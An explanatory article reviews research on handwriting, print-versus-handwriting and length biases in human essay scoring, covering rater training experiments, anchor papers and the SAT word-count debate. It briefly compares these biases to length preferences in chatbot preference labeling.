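# Remedies for length and handwriting bias in essay scoring, and their counterparts in chatbot preference annotation

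## How essays are scored and what counts as surface-feature bias

Essay scoring means assigning marks to extended writing, mainly in school examinations, admissions tests and language tests. Essays have no answer key, so testing programs hire raters to read and score them. Software now does some of the scoring, mostly by imitating human raters' scores. Raters should judge argument, organization and command of language, but experiments going back to the 1920s show that handwriting and visible errors also affect scores, and longer essays tend to score higher. Properties like these, which a person can see without judging the content, are called surface features. Testing programs have tried many remedies, from training raters to limiting the number of words. Companies that build chatbots now have a related problem, because the people they pay to compare answers tend to prefer the longer one.

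### One essay's path through a testing program

Before students take an essay test, its developers write a rubric, a description of what a text must do to earn each score. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021), a guide from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the TOEFL English test, gives a five-level example. A 5 goes to a well-articulated response that conveys its meaning clearly, and a 1 goes to a response with fundamental deficiencies in writing. This is holistic scoring, in which the rater gives one score for the whole text. In analytic scoring, the rater scores qualities such as development and grammar separately.

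Small changes in a rubric's wording can affect how closely raters agree. *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*, from the Center for Assessment, describes a rubric that reserved a 3 for a "thorough and accurate explanation" with at least two details that clearly supported the argument. The revised criterion was the required concept plus two supporting details. Revisions like this improved agreement between raters by as much as 30%, presumably because raters find it easier to count details than to judge thoroughness.

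Next, experts choose real responses and settle on a score for each. These anchor papers, which ETS calls exemplars, show raters what a 3 or a 4 looks like. McCaffrey and colleagues advise choosing responses at each score level that differ in length, vocabulary and approach. If every top-scoring anchor runs to two pages, raters may well conclude that a top score requires two pages.

The raters then train, usually in the sequence described in *Constructed-Response Scoring* by McClellan (2010), who directed human scoring in ETS's research division. They study scored samples and the reasons for each score, practice on more samples, and finally calibrate by working alone through a set that experts have already scored. A rater who falls short of the required agreement gets retraining and one more attempt. Raters who fail again can't score during that shift. Everyone calibrates again at the start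 of the next shift.

Calibration continues during live scoring. Supervisors mix responses with known scores in with the ordinary ones, and raters usually cannot tell them apart. Supervisors also rescore a sample of each rater's work, and two raters independently score some responses. When their scores differ by more than a set amount, many programs send the response to another rater, a step known as adjudication.

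*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) gives figures for these steps from an American program that tested about 1.7 million students in spring 2017. To qualify, a rater had to match the expert score on at least 70% of the responses in one of two ten-response sets, with no score in that set more than one point off. Responses with known scores made up 5% of live work, and a second rater scored 15% of responses. On a scale from 0 to 2, the 1,329 raters in the analysis differed from the expert score by 0.15 points on average. These were short written answers, and full essays are probably harder to score consistently. Ten responses are also too few to certify a rater with confidence, and earlier research found that such qualifying sets generally had low reliability.

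These procedures work well for catching rater severity, a rater's steady tendency to give lower scores than others do for the same work. A severe rater who takes half a point off every essay, long or short, stands out when compared with colleagues. A preference for neat handwriting is harder to catch if all the raters share it, because comparing them with each other won't reveal it, and comparing them with the expert scores helps only if the experts don't share it too. Both severity and a preference for neatness produce construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in scores that come from something the test's designers did not intend to measure.

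### The handwriting experiments

Handwriting is the easiest surface feature to isolate because a researcher can change it without changing the words. Graham, Harris and Hebert (2011), in *It Is More Than Just the Message*, describe an early study by James in 1927. Teachers scored four average high-school compositions, two in good handwriting and two in poor. Two months later they scored the same compositions with the handwriting reversed. The more legible papers scored nine points higher.

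Marshall and Powers (1969) had 70 trainee teachers score twelfth-grade writing for its content. Graham and colleagues calculated that poor handwriting lowered the scores by 0.38 standard deviations. Markham (1976) varied both handwriting and content quality, and *A Comparison of Word-Processed and Handwritten Essays From a Standardized Writing Assessment* (Wolfe, Bolton and colleagues, 1993) reports that teachers and student teachers scored the neater papers higher regardless of content quality. *Effects of Handwriting and Computer-Print on Composition Scores* (Russell and Tao, 2004) lists Chase (1986) alongside these two studies as finding higher scores for neat penmanship.

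Graham and colleagues pooled nine experiments and estimated that poor handwriting lowered scores by an average of 0.76 standard deviations. The drop was 1.03 for texts by school pupils and 0.39 for texts by college students. For a school pupil, that would move a paper from the middle of the distribution to somewhere between the 22nd and the 10th percentile. The "poor" versions in these experiments were not the worst handwriting a rater might see.

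The effect varies, though. Chase's 1979 experiment contributed an effect of almost zero to the pool. Chase had also told raters about each student's past achievement, and according to Wolfe and colleagues, the resulting expectations swayed scores more when the handwriting was hard to read. Huck and Bounds (1972) found that raters with neat handwriting favored neat essays, while raters with messy handwriting showed no preference.

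A more serious limitation is that raters received no training in any of the nine experiments. A literature review reported by the Qualifications and Curriculum Authority (QCA), a public body then involved in England's national curriculum tests, cited Baird (1998) and concluded that handwriting is less likely to bias experienced examiners who work from clear mark schemes. So the classic experiments show that teachers without rater training respond to handwriting, but they don't show how much of that response remains after the training and calibration of a large program.

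### Length as a fair sign or a cue

Unlike handwriting, length has serious defenders as a measure of argument, and its correlations with essay scores are large. *Wordiness* (Powers, 2005) reviewed studies of how the length of written responses relates to their quality. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) reports that most of the correlations in those studies fell between 0.50 and 0.70. Squaring those figures shows that length alone statistically accounts for between a quarter and a half of the variation in scores.

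One explanation is that length is a fair sign of quality. A writer who develops a point of view with two worked examples will use more words than one who gives none. In a foreign language, writing 300 words in half an hour is itself evidence of fluency. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite a study of primary-school writing in which length correlated at 0.62 with scores for meaning and communication but only 0.09 with scores for grammar and spelling. If raters simply gave longer texts higher scores on every criterion, the second correlation should be higher. But length may still make content in particular look richer than it is.

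The other explanation is that raters treat length as a cue and reward it for itself. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman argues that the strong correlation between length and score is a product of short, timed essays on topics students have hardly thought about. In Perelman's comparison, length predicts 40–60% of the variation in scores when students have 25 minutes, about 20% when they have an hour, and 10% or less when they have 72 hours. This pattern does not quite establish that raters reward length itself, because the figures come from several different tests and because writers under severe time pressure may really differ mainly in fluency, which length would reflect.

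Students can also lengthen an essay with little effort. In *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013) examined "shell language", stock phrasing that a student can attach to an essay on almost any topic. Such phrasing adds words without developing the essay's ideas, so a rater who rewards it is measuring the wrong thing.

### What a correlation leaves open

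A little algebra shows why the figures from Powers's review fit either explanation. Put quality (*Q*), length (*L*) and score (*S*) on standardized scales, and suppose that

*S* = *aQ* + *bL* + random error.

Suppose raters give weight *a* to quality and weight *b* to length for its own sake, where *b* is the bias in dispute. If quality and length correlate at *ρ*, then score and length correlate at *aρ* + *b*. This correlation is 0.60 if good writers write much more (*ρ* = 0.75) and raters ignore length (*a* = 0.8, *b* = 0). It is also 0.60 if good writers write only slightly more (*ρ* = 0.25) and raters lean heavily on length (*a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.45). Telling the two cases apart requires some knowledge of quality that does not come from the scores.

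Researchers can partly separate length bias from differences in writing ability by holding other measures of ability constant, such as reading test scores. But two students with equal reading scores may still differ in how well they write, so any remaining effect of length may not be bias.

An experiment is a better test of surface-feature bias. The most direct kind shows raters the same text in two forms, as the handwriting studies did. Length is hard to test this way because nobody can double an essay's length without changing its content. Adding examples develops the essay further, and padding makes it worse.

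The alternative is to give raters different texts of independently known quality. In *The effect of variations in handwriting and print on evaluation of student essays*, Klein and Taub (2005) gave 53 teachers compositions that impartial experts had all graded at 80%, varying the legibility, the writing tools and touches such as color and underlining. The teachers let the features they considered fair to count affect the grade and overlooked those they considered irrelevant, which suggests that some of this bias comes from what teachers choose to count rather than from inattention.

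For length, the weak point of this design is its measure of quality. Fleckenstein and colleagues matched long and short essays on scores from trained raters, then gave them to trainee teachers to score. If the trained raters rewarded length, a long essay with a 4 would be somewhat worse than a short essay with a 4. The comparison would then measure whether the trainees reward length more or less than the trained raters do, and could miss a bias that both groups share.

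### Agreement and validity

Testing programs mostly report how often raters agree, which is easy to mistake for accuracy. Reliability means that scores are consistent, including from one rater to another. Validity here means that scores reflect the quality of the writing. McClellan points out that one could measure examinees' height very reliably and learn nothing about their writing. The same applies to double scoring, because "raters can agree and both be wrong in the same way."

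In an invented example, the true quality of four essays is known. Raters A and B add a point for a long essay and subtract one for a short essay. Raters C and D ignore length, but each makes one error.

| Essay | Words | True quality | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Rater D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 400 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 200 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
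| 4 | 400 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Raters A and B agree on every essay, but all their scores are wrong. They score long essays two points higher on average than short ones, although the true difference is zero. Raters C and D agree only half the time, but each is right on three essays out of four, and their combined scores average the same for long and short essays. Averaging each pair's scores reduces the errors of C and D but not those of A and B, whose scores would also never trigger adjudication because they always agree.

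Something similar happens with real essays. *Does typing or handwriting exam responses make any difference?* (Lestari, 2024) reviews research on the presentation effect, the difference in score between the same text shown handwritten and in print. Raters generally score the handwritten version higher. They also agree more often about print. In one experiment, they gave identical scores to 76.1% of word-processed essays and 64.3% of handwritten ones. A program that moved to print would therefore see agreement rise, but would still not know which version had been getting the right score. The same caution applies to the reworded rubric. The Center for Assessment judges that it lost no validity, but the rise in agreement is not evidence of that.

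### Preference labels

Chatbot developers face the same question when they collect preference labels. An annotator, the counterpart of an essay rater, compares two or more chatbot answers to the same request, and the label records which one they think is better. Developers use many of these labels to train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its predictions to train the chatbot. A longer answer may win because it covers something the shorter one missed, or because it looks thorough to an annotator in a hurry. Developers can't tell which from how often longer answers win, or from how often annotators agree, since two annotators who both favor length will agree with each other. What counts as better also depends on the developer's guidelines, including any instructions about length. Fleckenstein and colleagues point out that essay-scoring software modeled on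 human ratings takes on the raters' biases. A reward model trained on biased labels can likewise apply the bias to every answer it judges.

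## Training raters to disregard handwriting and print: the Praxis and Massachusetts experiments

In the early 1990s, ETS was preparing to offer Praxis, its series of tests for new teachers, on computer as well as on paper, so raters would see a mix of typed and handwritten essays. Earlier experiments had found that neat handwriting scores higher than messy handwriting, and ETS's researchers expected typed essays to score higher too. Handwritten essays scored higher instead, and the researchers tried to remove the difference by training raters. A decade later, two researchers at Boston College tried again with a more thorough version of the training.

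### The Praxis experiment

The ETS study is Farnum, Fowles and colleagues (1992), *Will They Think Less of My Handwritten Essay If Others Word Process Theirs?* Later researchers usually cite its 1994 journal version under the name of Donald Powers, another member of the team. Education Week (1994) described the experiment. Thirty-two people taking a pilot version of the test each wrote one essay by hand and one on a computer. Professional typists then typed the handwritten essays, and copyists wrote out the computer essays by hand, keeping every mistake. Trained raters who did not know the purpose of the study scored all the papers.

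Handwritten versions scored higher on average, regardless of how the examinee had originally written the essay. Typing up a handwritten essay lowered its score significantly, while writing out a typed essay by hand raised its score only slightly. With so few examinees, this difference could be chance. It could also mean that copying slightly lowers an essay's score in either direction. Copying would then add to the drop from typing up a handwritten essay and offset some of the gain from writing out a typed one. An experiment that starts only from handwritten essays can't separate the effect of copying from the effect of print, because all its typed versions are copies.

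The ETS team had several explanations, which Russell and Tao later summarized. Raters may expect typed text to be a polished final product and judge it more strictly. They may feel closer to a writer whose handwriting they can see. When the handwriting is hard to read, they may give the writer the benefit of the doubt. Handwritten essays also look longer, which suggests more effort. According to Education Week, the team also noted that some handwritten essays showed signs of revision, which are invisible in a typed essay.

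These explanations are compatible with the earlier experiments, which compared different styles of handwriting. Messy handwriting makes a poor impression, but it also hides mistakes that are easier to see in print. In a 2003 study that Lestari reviews, handwritten essays outscored their typed versions by more when the handwriting was poor.

The ETS team recruited new raters for a second experiment and changed their training. The team told them about the presentation effect, instructed them to apply the same criteria to handwritten and typed essays, and double-spaced the typed essays to make them look longer. The gap between the two versions shrank by about 25% on average. Farnum and colleagues considered the remaining effect small and expected it to change few decisions, if any, about who qualified to teach. They still advised ETS to adopt the new training and monitor the effect throughout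 live scoring.

Twenty years later, the ETS scientist Bridgeman (2012), in *Why Bother with Research When We Have Common Sense?*, wrote that raters who knew about their leniency could "greatly reduce, although not totally eliminate" the gap. "Greatly" seems too strong for a reduction of a quarter. The cause of the reduction is also unclear, because the training, the spacing and the raters all changed at once. Powers and Farnum (1997), in *Effects of Mode of Presentation on Essay Scores*, found that handwriting still had a slight advantage, and that it made no difference whether raters read the essays on screen or on paper.

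### What the Massachusetts raters had not noticed

Russell and Tao first repeated the ETS comparison with 172 essays that fourth-, eighth- and tenth-graders had handwritten for a question from the Massachusetts state test. They presented each essay in its original handwriting, in single-spaced type, and in larger, double-spaced type. Two raters scored each version, each giving up to 6 points for topic development and up to 4 for English conventions such as grammar and spelling. Their combined score could range from 4 to 20.

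The handwritten versions scored 2.0 points higher than the single-spaced ones in fourth grade, 2.2 in eighth and 1.4 in tenth. Double spacing made little difference in the two lower grades. In tenth grade the double-spaced essays scored lower than the single-spaced ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Russell and Tao inferred that the training, rather than the spacing, may have narrowed the gap at ETS.

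They also measured how many more mistakes readers miss in handwriting than in print. Two people read 30 of the eighth-grade essays, half in each form, and marked every error they noticed. On average, the readers marked 8.2 spelling errors in a typed essay and 4.7 in a handwritten one. Since both forms contained the same errors, the readers missed in handwriting about two in five of the misspellings that they caught in print. They also marked about four times as many confusing passages in the typed versions.

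When Russell and Tao asked the raters whether they had applied different standards to handwritten and typed essays, none at first said they had. They offered explanations only after hearing about the presentation effect. Nearly all the teachers said that their own students usually draft on paper and type the final version, and that in hindsight they might have been harsher on typed work. Four said handwriting gave them a stronger connection to the writer, and one added that crossings-out made it seem that students "really tried hard". These explanations are weak evidence of what caused the effect, because the raters gave them after learning the result. Their first answers are more useful because they show that the raters were unaware of a bias of one to two points.

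### Extra training for four raters

The training experiment followed a few months later. In *The Influence of Computer-Print on Rater Scores*, Russell and Tao (2004) took a new sample of 60 handwritten eighth-grade essays and made three typed versions of each: one in Times New Roman, one in a script font that resembled handwriting, and one in Times New Roman with the spelling corrected. Twelve new raters, eleven of them teachers, received the same three hours of standard training for the Massachusetts test.

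Eight of these raters, who knew nothing about the presentation effect, scored all four forms in pairs. Raters 1 and 2, for example, scored essays 1–15 in handwriting, 16–30 in ordinary type, 31–45 in script and 46–60 with corrected spelling. The other pairs rotated through the forms in the same way, and no rater scored the same essay twice. Every pair therefore contributed equally to each form's average, so a severe pair could not lower the average for just one form.

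The other four raters received extra training, in which the researchers:

1. reviewed past research on the presentation effect with them;
2. showed them responses from an earlier study in both forms, so that they could compare how long each looked and how visible its errors were;
3. had them score four responses in both forms and discuss any differences in the scores, especially the influence of appearance;
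4. suggested keeping a mental count of mechanical errors while reading;
5. encouraged them to think about what was influencing their judgment before they settled on a score.

These four raters then scored the 60 essays, each of them seeing half in handwriting and half in ordinary type.

| Raters | Form of essay | Topic development (max. 12) | Conventions (max. 8) | Total (max. 20) | Exact agreement on total |
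|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Handwritten | 8.85 | 6.45 | 15.30 | 47% |
| Standard training | Typed | 8.03 | 5.98 | 14.02 | 33% |
| Standard training | Script font | 9.10 | 6.65 | 15.75 | 55% |
| Standard training | Typed, spelling corrected | 8.37 | 6.47 | 14.83 | 50% |
| Extra training | Handwritten | 8.78 | 6.28 | 15.07 | 27% |
| Extra training | Typed | 8.73 | 6.48 | 15.22 | 30% |

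Raters with standard training scored typed essays 1.28 points lower than the same essays in handwriting, a gap of almost half a standard deviation. Raters with extra training scored the typed versions 0.15 points higher, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Correcting the spelling closed 0.82 points of the 1.28-point gap. Because this gain was not statistically significant, Russell and Tao concluded that visible spelling errors explain only a fraction of the effect at best. But the estimated gain is most of the gap, and 60 essays are too few to rule out a large role for spelling. Some of the gain was probably deserved, though, because correct spelling makes an essay better.

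### Whether the effect was "eliminated"

Russell and Tao wrote that the training had eliminated the presentation effect, although they called their evidence preliminary and asked for a larger replication. The evidence that the training reduced the effect is fairly good. The gaps in total scores and in conventions scores differed significantly between the two groups of raters. The gap in topic development shrank from 0.82 points to 0.05, but the difference between the groups was not significant.

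The training may not have removed the whole penalty for typing. The reported test implies a margin of error of about 0.9 points either way, so typed essays could still have been losing up to about 0.8 points. A test that matched the two versions of each essay would probably give a narrower margin, but accounting for there being only four raters would widen it again, because another four might respond differently to the same training.

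These raters had also reviewed the research and knew what the researchers hoped to find. They could have closed the gap by adding a point whenever they saw a typed essay, without reading any differently. Live raters would know about the bias too, so the training could still be useful. But each rater scored only 60 essays, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen after several weeks of live scoring.

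The extra training worked mainly by raising the typed scores, which rose by 1.2 points compared with the other raters' scores, while the handwritten scores fell by about 0.2. Russell and Tao saw this as an advantage for testing programs, which could let students type without disrupting comparisons with earlier years. The training made the treatment of typed and handwritten essays more equal, but whether it made the scores more accurate is less clear, since the study had no independent measure of quality. If typed essays scored low because raters took them for final drafts, the typed scores were too harsh and raising them was correct. But if they scored low because raters could see misspellings that handwriting had hidden, then arguably the typed scores for conventions were accurate and the handwritten scores should have come down. In that case, the extra training may have taught raters to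 forgive errors that the rubric told them to count.

The extra training removed most of the bias that raters had in common, but it did little to bring individual raters' scores closer together. Pairs of raters who received it gave identical totals to only 27% of handwritten essays and 30% of typed ones, compared with 47% and 33% for the other raters, so a program that looked only at exact agreement would have judged the training a failure. The retrained raters did come within a point of each other somewhat more often, on 84% of handwritten essays and 81% of typed ones, compared with 77% and 71%.

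### Other raters, and a bias in the opposite direction

Raters don't always favor handwriting. *Presentation-mode effects in large-scale writing assessments* (Canz, Hoffmann and Kania, 2020) used 430 essays that German students in ninth and tenth grade had written by hand. Teams of intensively trained raters scored the originals and typed transcripts for content and style. The typed versions scored about 0.1 scale points higher on each quality. The effect was small, roughly a fifth of a standard deviation of the differences between paired scores, but the sample was much larger than in the American studies. The size of the effect depended on the text's quality, grammatical errors and genre.

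If these raters had learned to be more generous to typed essays, the gap would have widened. A program therefore needs to measure which way its own raters are biased before it trains them to correct the bias. The German result also shows that intensive scoring training alone does not stop raters from being influenced by whether an essay is handwritten or printed.

Lestari notes that most of the studies are at least 20 years old and raises the possibility that expectations have shifted. As typing has become routine, raters may have stopped taking type for a final draft, which could have changed the direction of the bias. More recent evidence does not settle whether it has. Guapacha-Chamorro and Chaves-Varón (2024), in *Scoring and Consequential Validity Evidence of Computer- and Paper-Based Writing Tests*, took texts by 38 university students of English, typed up the handwritten ones and copied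 the typed ones by hand, and gave all the versions to three lecturers. The lecturers gave higher scores to handwritten texts, particularly for organization and language use. This was true of both originals and copies, so copying alone can't explain the preference.

In *Typing compared with handwriting for essay examinations at university* (2010), Mogey, Paterson and colleagues had four experienced raters score 37 mock examination essays in theology at the University of Edinburgh. Handwritten versions averaged 55.1 and typed versions 53.2, not a significant difference. Differences between raters affected the marks far more than typing or handwriting did. One student's four marks spanned 38 points.

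Raters' opposite biases can also cancel out in an average. For the Georgia State University dissertation *A Comparative Analysis of Human and AI-Based Assessments of Second Language Essays*, Karimi had ten human raters and GPT-4 score 75 handwritten essays and their typed transcripts. Preliminary results showed no significant difference between the forms overall, but seven of the ten human raters had a statistically significant bias related to the form. All ten said they preferred scoring typed essays, yet some scored the handwritten versions more favorably. GPT-4 was generally consistent, though its scores for particular qualities also varied with the form.

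This result matters for the Massachusetts experiment because its evidence of success was an average over four raters. One rater may have overcorrected while another still favored handwriting, and their biases could have canceled out in the average. Individual students would still have gained or lost depending on which rater they got. A larger replication could check each rater separately, but Lestari found that research on whether training reduces this bias was still very limited in 2024.

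Testing organizations have nevertheless adopted the idea. In *Handwriting versus typing exam scripts* (2024), Lestari writes that Cambridge, which is introducing digital versions of its school examinations, will train its raters on digital and paper examinations together. Lestari also recommends making raters aware that presentation could bias them. In Massachusetts, where the anchor papers were all handwritten, an untrained rater who had caught herself applying different standards to typed essays said it would have helped to see anchors in both forms.

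### Changing what the raters see

A program could also change how the essays look instead of training the raters. The script font in Russell and Tao's experiment appeared to work very well. Essays typed in that font scored 15.75, slightly above the handwritten originals, and raters agreed with each other more often than on any other format.

Russell and Tao rejected the font after interviewing the raters. Four of the eight complained that the script was very hard to read. One wrote on the score sheet that the best they could do was "scan for predictable features", and two others tended to score on a general impression. The presentation effect seems to have disappeared partly because the raters were no longer reading carefully. The high agreement does not show careful reading, since raters who skim for the same features will often arrive at the same score.

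Typing up every handwritten essay would be more thorough, because all the raters would see the essays in the same form. In 2004, Russell and Tao thought this impractical for large programs, but software has since made it much cheaper. No More Marking, a company that runs writing assessments mainly for schools in England, asks teachers to compare two pieces of writing and choose the better one, much as annotators do with chatbot answers. Its *Human judging with AI transcriptions* describes buttons, added in 2025, that let teachers switch between a student's handwriting and an AI transcript.

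No More Marking's *Can AI solve handwriting bias?* gives an example of why teachers might need transcripts. A teacher and an AI system disagreed about which of two pieces was better. When the teacher looked again, she decided that one piece's poor handwriting had unduly influenced her. The company normally collects 20 judgments on each piece, which it expects to cancel out most individual biases. But averaging would not remove a dislike of messy handwriting that most teachers share, whereas a transcript hides the handwriting.

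The transcript has to be faithful, though. No More Marking's *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) reports that the company's AI sometimes improves the writing as it transcribes, adding sense that the original lacks, and that this can lead to wrong judgments. The company has a system for catching such errors. People make similar mistakes, but on a smaller scale. Russell and Tao checked 3,524 words of their own transcripts and found three mistakes, two of which corrected a student's misspelling. A faithful transcript also exposes mistakes that handwriting would have hidden, so switching to transcripts could lower everyone's scores if raters keep using handwritten anchor papers.

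### Showing raters their own error

The ETS team told its raters about the bias, and the gap between handwritten and typed scores fell by a quarter. Russell and Tao also demonstrated the bias to their raters by having them score four responses in both forms, and the gap nearly vanished. The demonstration can't be credited with the whole improvement, because too much else differed between the two experiments and neither tested it separately. There is good reason to think it helped, though. Raters in the first Massachusetts study had denied using different standards, probably sincerely. A rater who gives a handwritten response 5 and its typed copy 4 can see that at least one score must be wrong, because the words are the same, without needing an expert to judge the writing.

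The effect of length is harder to isolate than that of handwriting or print, because lengthening an essay also changes its content. Changing the spacing or font makes the same words fill more pages, but this tests only whether raters respond to how long an essay looks. Double spacing had no consistent effect in Massachusetts.

The nearest equivalent would be to pad an essay. A trainer could add 150 words of repetition and stock phrases to a 300-word response, with no new reasons or examples. Raters would score the two versions some weeks apart, so that they were less likely to remember the first. They wouldn't need to agree on how good the essay was, only that the padding had not improved it. Anyone who gave the padded version a higher score would have rewarded length alone.

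In the earlier equation, with weight *a* on quality and *b* on length, padding changes the expected score by *a*Δ*Q* + *b*Δ*L*. Padding adds length but probably lowers quality, so the expected score rises only if the length term outweighs the quality term. A higher score for the padded version would therefore be evidence of bias, apart from random error. An equal score would not rule out bias, because the rater might have penalized the repetition and rewarded the length equally.

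Trainers could also do the reverse and cut a wordy essay while keeping all its points. That would be closer to the mistake raters may make with real essays, but it would cause more disagreement, because one rater may regard a second example as padding while another thinks the essay needs it. The raters would have to agree on the example's value before the exercise could show any of them a mistake.

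## The SAT essay: anchor papers and the reward for length

Anchor papers can teach raters to reward length if the high-scoring ones are all long and the low-scoring ones are all short. In 2005 a critic of the SAT, the American college admissions test, counted the words in its published sample essays, including those used to train raters. He found that scores followed word counts almost exactly. The College Board, which owns the test, replied with a study of live essays in which the relationship was much weaker.

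### How a panel chooses anchor papers

A panel of experienced raters and subject experts reads a large number of real responses and agrees on a score for each one it might use as an anchor. McCaffrey and colleagues insist on a true consensus, because an anchor with a doubtful score can lead raters into errors later. The panel therefore has good reason to skip responses its members disagree about and keep those they all score the same.

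ETS uses these agreed scores in both training and live scoring. *Guidelines for Constructed-Response and Other Performance Assessments* (Baldwin, Fowles and Livingston, 2005) distinguishes benchmarks from rangefinders. Benchmarks usually carry their scores and give trainees a clear example of each level. Rangefinders usually don't, so trainees can practice scoring a wider variety of responses. Supervisors also mix responses with known scores into live work. According to McClellan, experts choose clear examples of each level for this, so the set leaves out borderline essays.

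During live scoring, raters can go back to the anchors to decide which level a new essay most resembles. Winerip (2005) reported in the New York Times article *SAT Essay Test Rewards Length and Ignores Errors* that the SAT's raters were told to read each essay once and spend only two to three minutes on it. A rater can see at a glance how much of the page an essay fills, but needs to read closely to judge whether the second example supports the argument.

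### What certification and calibration can catch

Baldwin and colleagues give an example rule for certifying raters before they score live essays on a six-point scale. A rater must give exactly the right score to at least 25 of 50 responses, and no more than two scores can be off by more than a point.

A rater with a strong length bias could pass this test. Suppose 25 of the responses are long, 25 are short, and the two groups are equally good. A rater scores 12 of the long ones a point too high, 12 of the short ones a point too low, and the rest correctly. That makes 26 exact scores and no large errors, yet the rater has scored long essays almost a full point higher on average than short ones of the same quality. To catch this, the program would have to count the errors and also check whether they go in different directions for long and short essays.

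ETS has also studied whether raters of the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, need to calibrate before every shift. Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, had 46 experienced raters score up to 630 essays each. The effect of calibrating on the first day lasted through at least three days of scoring, and the researchers concluded that daily calibration may not be necessary. However, the mix of good and bad essays may not have matched what raters see in live scoring, and accuracy may also have depended on the type of essay question.

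McCaffrey and colleagues recommend further training for raters after a long gap between scoring sessions. But if the panel gives too much credit for length, even a well-calibrated rater will too.

### Perelman's word counts

The SAT introduced its essay in March 2005. Students had 25 minutes to write by hand on a broad question, such as whether failure is necessary for success. Two raters each scored the essay from 1 to 6, and their scores added up to a total between 2 and 12. A third rater settled any large disagreement.

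That month Les Perelman, a director of undergraduate writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), attended a conference panel on the new test. Longer essays seemed to him to score higher regardless of content. A man from the College Board told him he was jumping to conclusions, so Perelman went back to his hotel room and started counting words. In an interview published by the public radio station WUNC (2005), he said that when he reached the unscored samples, he realized he could score them before reading them.

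Over the following weeks, according to Winerip, Perelman went through every scored sample the College Board had made public: 15 in a booklet for high schools, 23 on its website and 16 anchor papers used to train raters. Scores rose almost directly with length, from 1 for the shortest essays, at about 100 words, to 6 for the longest, at about 400. Perelman said anyone who went by length alone would "be right over 90 percent of the time". Salon's *Testing, testing* (2005) reports that he guessed the scores of ten unread samples from their length and got all ten right.

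One sample essay used to train raters discussed the dangers of secrecy, drawing on *Madame Bovary*. It had a perfect 6, although Salon quotes a sentence from it saying that eradicating secrecy might eliminate "many problems, such as internal division, but also possibly hate". The essay may have deserved its score for other reasons, but a trainee who studied it could easily conclude that such filler does no harm or even helps.

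College Board officials told Winerip that the link between length and score was weaker than Perelman claimed. They said raters also rewarded good short essays and that the College Board had made a mistake by not releasing any. Chiara Coletti, one of its vice presidents, told Salon that some short essays accomplish an amazing amount, "but it's rare". The College Board believed that longer essays should generally score higher, and it trusted its raters to recognize the exceptions.

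A student in Oregon told Salon that she and her friends heard about Perelman's finding on the way to the May test, "so we all tried to write as much as possible."

### The College Board's 2,820 essays

In 2007 the College Board published a fuller reply, *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, by its researchers Kobrin, Deng and Shaw. They studied 2,820 essays from the March, May and June 2005 tests, answering six questions, and chose the sample to represent the main ethnic and language groups properly. Temporary staff counted the words and paragraphs and noted whether each essay reached the second page.

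The essays averaged 290 words, and the longest ran to 619. Length correlated with total score at 0.62, statistically accounting for 39% of the variation in scores. The correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.68 across the six questions. It was much the same for boys and girls and across ethnic groups.

The standard deviation was 81.5 words for length and 1.7 points for the total score. These figures give the average difference in score that went with each extra word:

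0.62 × 1.7 ÷ 81.5 ≈ 0.013 points per word

Each additional 100 words was associated with about 1.3 more points on the 2-to-12 scale. The expected score was about 8.4 for a 390-word essay and 7.1 for an essay of average length, 290 words.

Adding 100 words would not necessarily raise a student's score by 1.3 points, because the longer essays came from different students, many of whom probably also had more ideas or more fluent English. The earlier equation, in which raters give separate weights to quality and length, produced a correlation of 0.60 in two very different cases. An extra 100 words that did nothing for the essay's quality would add nothing to its score in the case where raters ignored length, but about 0.9 points in the case where they gave length a weight of 0.45.

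Kobrin and colleagues had one measure that depended less on raters, the student's score for the whole writing section. Three-quarters of that score came from multiple-choice questions on grammar and style, and it correlated with essay length at 0.42. The essay also counted toward the score, but its share was too small to explain most of the correlation, so students who wrote longer essays tended to do better on the multiple-choice questions as well. This supports the College Board's view that length is partly a fair sign of ability, though knowing grammar is not the same as being able to build an argument.

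The second-page figures come closer to isolating a surface feature. Some students believed that reaching the second page would raise their scores by making the essay look long. The 84% of students who reached it averaged 7.4, and the rest averaged 5.3. Most of this gap reflected word count. After Kobrin and colleagues adjusted for it, the averages were 7.2 and 6.5. The remaining 0.7-point gap is about what 55 extra words would predict.

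Two essays with the same number of words can fill different amounts of paper if one student has larger handwriting, so raters may have been responding partly to how long an essay looked. But the adjustment for word count assumed that each extra word goes with the same gain in score. If the first 200 words matter more than the next 200, some of the effect of word count would show up as an effect of reaching the second page. Larger handwriting could also have raised scores because it may be easier to read. Whether an essay reached the second page explained only another 1.5% of the variation in scores after accounting for word count.

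Kobrin and colleagues argued that an essay needs a certain length to develop a point of view, one of the things raters are supposed to reward. They also pointed to a 220-word essay that scored 11 and a 329-word essay that scored a perfect 12. These examples show that SAT raters could give high scores to fairly short essays, but they are exceptions. The average relationship between length and score predicts only about 6.2 for a 220-word essay.

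The study did not settle whether raters were biased, but it recommended an experiment that might. Researchers would write essays on the same topic with the same examples, differing only in length, and have raters score them in the usual way.

### Why the samples followed length so closely

Kobrin and colleagues concluded that the correlation between essay length and score was not nearly as high as critics had claimed. They and Perelman could both be right, because he had described the published samples and they had described live essays. That doesn't explain why scores followed length so much more closely in the samples.

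Length tracks score more closely in a set of sample essays than in live essays, partly because the set has to illustrate every score level. Most live essays score near the middle, and essays with similar scores often differ in length for many reasons. A set with as many 1s and 6s as 3s and 4s contains far more extreme cases, which makes the link between length and score easier to see.

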